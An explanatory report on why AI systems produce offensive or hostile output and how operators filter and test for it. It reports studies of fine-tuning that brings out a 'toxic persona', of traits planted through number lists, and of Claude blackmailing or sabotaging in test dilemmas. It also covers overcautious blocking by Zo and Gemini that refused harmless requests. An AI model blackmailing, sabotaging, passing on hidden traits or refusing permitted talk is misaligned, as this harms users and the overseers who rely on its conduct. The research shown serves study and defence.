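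The most powerful feature was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed the hostility of the fine-tuned models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing one feature changed the behaviour in both directions. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

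Some of the resulting hostility concerned particular groups. Vetter and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that made the model set rules for how men and women should behave. At the feature's best setting, 35% of the answers were misaligned, a higher share than after any harmful fine-tuning of that model.

Monitoring these features may help developers notice trouble early. In OpenAI's tests, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model's answers still looked harmless.

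Anthropic's researchers reached similar conclusions by a simpler method in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). They started from a description of a trait, such as "evil", and had the model answer the same questions with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to avoid it. The persona vector is

(average internal numbers with the trait) − (average internal numbers without it).

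Steering with this vector can strengthen or weaken the trait. The same vector can be used to monitor a model for unwanted changes, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

If the explanation is right, the characters should exist before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, confirmed this with saved copies of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Vectors for "evil" and "impolite" could steer the model after only 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors still steered the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3. Post-training made the traits harder to bring out but did not remove them. This agrees with the earlier finding that preference training left GPT-2's toxic components almost unchanged.

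### Why villains on the web are only part of the answer

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the harmful characters back to human writing by running a million web pages through the models and checking which ones activated the harmful features most. Many were descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, or sarcastic blog posts about politics. Few filters would remove a page about a film villain, and most readers would not want it removed.

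However, the models did not become hostile when the researchers fine-tuned them on the human-written text, lightly cleaned and paired with suitable questions. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. The researchers also had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, with far fewer incoherent answers. The rate was 4.0% when the new questions and answers were based on random pages.

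OpenAI's experiments support the same conclusion. After training on human-written code with security flaws, or on people's wrong answers to mathematics questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time as long as it remained coherent. One possible reason is that a harmful answer in the assistant's own format leads the model to associate the assistant with a villain, while a web page about a villain teaches it nothing about how an assistant behaves. The format and the machine-written style changed together in these tests, so either could be responsible.

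Ordinary human mistakes therefore seem less dangerous as training data than the first experiments suggested. The posts from X are only a partial exception. They made Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests, as many kinds of fine-tuning do, but nobody showed that it began to produce hateful content unprompted. Machine-written answers are a greater concern because developers increasingly train on them.

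### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Training on another model's output carries a further risk, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program removed every answer containing anything but numbers and separators. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it about cats, and asked for its favourite animal. The student named cats more often than before.

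The researchers reported that misalignment could pass through numbers too. No single list of numbers is hostile, so reading the data would not reveal the problem. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, probably because imitating the teacher pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's. If both started from the same weights, this also moves the student towards the teacher's preference, but a different network would store that preference in another way.

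Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, showed that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and learning a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complicated that addition can be. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about favourite animals and the like. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share depended heavily on the rank.

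| LoRA rank | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, leaving out the prompt used in the student's training reduced the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. Llama 3.1 did not acquire the preferences at all.

These results make it unlikely that hostility regularly spreads between chatbots through meaningless data. It is unclear whether this also holds for OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Someone who wanted to plant a trait could also look for the settings that work best. For example, Nief and colleagues found a stronger preference for wolves when the system prompt called the Qwen model "Claude".

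### When good behaviour spreads

Good training can also carry over to unrelated situations. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become hostile after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used the same amount of good health advice instead, which had nothing to do with programming, the figure was 0.5%. This quick recovery fits the idea that the original training had mainly brought out a different character.

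Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would improve Claude's conduct more broadly. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which Claude could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

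A very different set of examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the test as with 85 million tokens of the improved test-like dilemmas, and it behaved better in a separate, wider assessment. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Leaving out this step raised the rate of bad conduct from about 1% to 19%.

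Training on text that contained no example conversations also helped. After Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models were first trained on different documents about their intended values, then given identical training on how to behave, and they ended up with different values. What a model learns from an example can therefore depend on its earlier training, much as the effect of training on insecure code depended on why the user wanted the code.

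None of these experiments measured racism. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of bad conduct on the test but not in separate audits, so relying on one score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

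Researchers are still working out how to predict how far the effects of good training will spread. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internal workings to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Training Llama to rate two dialects equally on one kind of task did not reliably make it do so on another, so a developer who wants a chatbot to treat people fairly still has to test it on tasks outside its training.

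## Blocking and testing what a system says

The operator's software can check an answer before the user sees it, using a list of forbidden words, a ban on whole subjects or a classifier's score. Like the edits xAI made to Grok's instructions, such a check does not change the model's weights, so a company can add one within hours of a scandal. The model still writes offensive answers as often as before, but fewer reach the user.

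### Watson and the Urban Dictionary

IBM needed such a filter for Watson, a question-answering computer that beat human opponents on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson had trouble with slang, so the IBM researcher Eric Brown tried to teach it the Urban Dictionary, a website of slang definitions. *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'* (Lev-Ram, 2013) reports that Watson could not tell polite language from profanity and, in tests, used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher.

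Brown's team of 35 built a filter to stop Watson from swearing and deleted the Urban Dictionary from its memory. Deleting it might not have been enough, because Watson had also learned rude words from Wikipedia, which is too useful to delete for that reason. To remove a source completely from a current language model, developers would have to retrain the model without it.

### A list that blocks Pakistan

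The simplest filters search for listed strings of letters. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes a free program called wordfilter, which discards a Twitter bot's message if a listed string appears anywhere in it, even inside a longer word. This catches plurals and other variants of a slur. But one British slur consists of the first four letters of "Pakistan", so the program also discards every message that names the country. Its creator said he was willing to block "Pakistan" and "homogenous" to miss fewer slurs.

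Matching only whole words would stop the filter from blocking "Pakistan", but it would miss any variant or misspelling that nobody had put on the list. It would still block people who quote a slur to object to it. The company avoids a scandal by giving up some harmless uses of a word, as Google did when it removed the "gorilla" label.

### Zo's forbidden subjects

Microsoft went further with Tay's successor, Zo, programming it to avoid politics and religion altogether. A reporter who chatted with Zo for more than a year described the results in the Quartz article *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*.

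| User's message | Zo's response |
|---|---|
| "I get bullied sometimes" | Sympathy, and a question about what happened |
| "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" | A refusal to talk about religion or politics |
| "We have church on Sunday" | Agreement to meet, but only until work |
| A remark that a song "played at my bar mitzvah" | A condescending dismissal |

If the user kept returning to a forbidden subject, Zo ended the conversation. This measure against racism had made the chatbot ruder to Muslim and Jewish teenagers than to Christian ones. Microsoft declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" set off the block. After Quartz asked about the problem, Zo blocked some words slightly less strictly. When someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, it now tried to change the subject before eventually ending the conversation.

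The block also let offensive remarks through. In July 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a reporter. According to Neowin, Zo declined to discuss politics when the reporter typed "Sarah palin". When the reporter then asked about healthcare, Zo replied, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent." It also commented on the capture of Osama bin Laden after a message that contained only his name.

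Microsoft said such replies were rare and that it had acted to prevent them. It had seen no organised attempt to corrupt Zo, so hostile users probably weren't the cause. Microsoft had based Zo's personality on public conversations and some private chats, and the remark about the Quran reads like something a person once typed. The block probably checked the user's message for certain words, and "healthcare" was not among them. Checking Zo's reply for the word "Quran" would also have missed the remark, because the reply misspelled it.

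Zo therefore made both errors a block can make, stopping harmless talk and missing harmful talk. A longer list would have missed less harmful talk but offended more users like the bullied Muslim, and a shorter one would have done the reverse. Neither could have fixed the underlying fault, because the list detected subjects regardless of what anyone said about them.

Some offensive replies contain no words that a blocklist could reasonably include. Schlesinger and colleagues told Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked what it thought of them. Zo answered "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from the south-east of North America. The researchers considered this racist because it treated very different peoples as interchangeable. The reply may have been only a clumsy association, but blocking the names of Indigenous peoples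 would have been worse than letting it through.

### Gemini's diverse Nazis

An operator can also steer a system's answers instead of blocking them, but the correction can go too far. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that image generators have often drawn white people when a request did not mention race. Google tried to avoid this in an image feature it added to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got racially diverse groups, and MobileSyrup reports that the feature also added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers.

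Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people about three weeks after the feature's launch. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want that. But Google had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

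The first of these errors can easily arise. Suppose software assigns each person in a picture to one of four ethnic groups at random. This gives a reasonable variety of doctors. But if a historical scene has four people and only one of the groups fits it, all four people will fit the scene in only about one picture in 256. The software has to work out from the request whether variety makes sense.

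Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested this idea on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. When they varied sex and race at random, the pictures became more diverse but included more people who did not fit the request. They then used a language model, Llama 3, to identify which characteristics a request left open and add suitable ones to it. This gave the best results for both diversity and fit to the request.

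The same study tested nine image generators on 60 requests, with 100 pictures for each. By 2025 most generators, including Google's Imagen 3, rarely added people who didn't fit the request, but they showed too narrow a range of people where variety was appropriate. Adobe's Firefly showed the widest range and made more historical mistakes. The test is small, and some of its categories are doubtful. For example, it counts "Olympic medal winner" among the requests that imply a particular race.

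### What Google put in its place

In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the 2024 pictures "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more testing. That August, Google replaced the underlying model, Imagen 2, with Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* says the company had improved its test sets and its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Pictures of people returned first for paying customers writing in English. Google still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children.

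Google has since released several image models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists historically accurate scenes among the model's suitable uses. It describes data filtering, post-training and output filters, but gives no error rates for the filters.

Google had once added too much diversity to its pictures, but evidence from another of its models points to the older problem of too little. Mucher's team asked Google's Imagen 4 Fast and two competitors for pictures of people with particular jobs, surnames or home towns, using 150 requests and 100 pictures for each. They compared the results with US census data. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than the other two models did, and gave people lighter and more uniform skin. The study used the cheap, fast version of each model, and used another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the race of the people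 in the pictures. It also tested Imagen directly, so the Gemini app may behave differently.

### Classifiers that check each answer

Many current filters are classifiers that score a text in several categories, such as hate or threats. The operator sets a threshold and decides what the software does with text that scores above it. The software can withhold the text, attach a warning or send a doubtful case to a human moderator. Jigsaw advises against leaving these decisions entirely to its Perspective classifier, but a chatbot that replies within seconds leaves little time for a moderator to step in.

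*Lost in Moderation* measured both kinds of error in five commercial services. The table shows its results for 50,000 comments in which any hatred was explicit and 33,000 posts in which it was mostly implied.

| Service | Explicit: harmless texts flagged | Explicit: hateful texts missed | Implied: harmless texts flagged | Implied: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
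| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed at least a fifth of the implied hatred. OpenAI's, which also filters hate speech for ChatGPT, missed more than half. The researchers ran these tests in 2024, and the companies may have improved their services since. But the researchers left out explicit comments on which the annotators disagreed, and these would probably have caused more errors.

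The choice of threshold accounts for some of the mistakes. On the ToxiGen texts, which mostly avoid slurs, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Yet when a hateful sentence was paired with a harmless one, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more hateful sentences, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

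A chatbot's operator has a strong reason not to lower the threshold for blocking an answer. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is hateful and that the filter has the same error rates as Amazon's did on explicit comments. Out of a million answers, it would block 919 of the 1,000 hateful ones and about 75,000 harmless ones. Users would notice blocked harmless answers far more often than hateful ones, so the operator would probably raise the threshold and let more hateful answers through.

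False positives can also fall mainly on one group, as they did with Zo. *Lost in Moderation* gave Google's service 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jews, half of them hateful, and the service flagged 385. Filters also have trouble with creative writing. In an earlier study described in the same paper, OpenAI's models wrote 3,309 synopses of popular American television shows, and the company's own filter flagged a substantial share of them.

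Because these classifiers score one text at a time, they would also miss unequal advice like that in Google's AI Overviews.

### What a clean test proves

Before release, a developer can put thousands of questions to a system and count the offensive answers. Even if there are none, the system may still produce some later. Let *p* be the true share of offensive answers. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when

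*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The developer can therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The table applies this to a chatbot that gives 100 million replies a day.

| Tests, all clean | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Offensive replies a day at that rate |
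|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 30 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

If a chatbot sends 100 million replies a day and 100,000 tests produce no offensive reply, the number of offensive replies could be zero, but it could also be 3,000 a day. Ruling out more than one a day would take 300 million tests, equal to three days of the chatbot's traffic.

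These limits are optimistic because they assume the judge recognises every offensive answer. People cannot read 100,000 answers quickly, so developers use automatic judges. A judge that missed 53.4% of offensive answers, as OpenAI's filter did with implied hatred, would raise the limit from 3,000 a day to about 6,400. The limits also assume that the tests are independent. If the 100,000 questions are 1,000 questions, each in 100 slightly different wordings, they may provide little more evidence than 1,000 tests.

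A developer who trains a model to avoid a failure and then repeats the same test learns even less, because the model may have improved only on that test's questions.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

The calculation also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, which they don't. Suppose the tests cover 99% of the questions users ask, and the chatbot never answers those offensively. On the remaining 1%, it gives an offensive answer once in 1,000 times. At 100 million replies a day, that is 1,000 offensive replies, and more tests on the familiar questions would not reveal them.

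Gemini's historical pictures are an example, since Google had prepared for requests for pictures of dog walkers and football players but not of Nazi soldiers. Testers can add such cases once they know about them. Google DeepMind already bases some of its picture-quality tests on popular uses of earlier models, but popular uses are the least likely to reveal a rare failure.

A staged release tests a system with real users while limiting the damage. If a chatbot would give 100 million replies a day to all of a company's users, releasing it first to 1% of them would reduce that to about a million. A failure that occurs three times in 100,000 replies would then happen about 30 times on the first day instead of 3,000. If users reported only one case in ten, the company would still hear of about three and could fix the problem before the full release.

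According to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, Google let free users generate pictures of people with Imagen 3 some months after its paying customers. But the first users may not resemble the later ones. English-speaking subscribers would be unlikely to discover that a system insults people in Persian, so a company needs to watch for new failures each time it adds a language or a country.

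Incident reports also help other developers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, lists Quartz's 2018 article about Zo under the same incident as Tay. A developer who reads both accounts can test a new chatbot for racist replies and for refusals to talk to Muslims. The reports are a poor guide to how often a failure happens, because nobody files one about an ordinary answer, and users do not recognise some failures or do not bother to report them.
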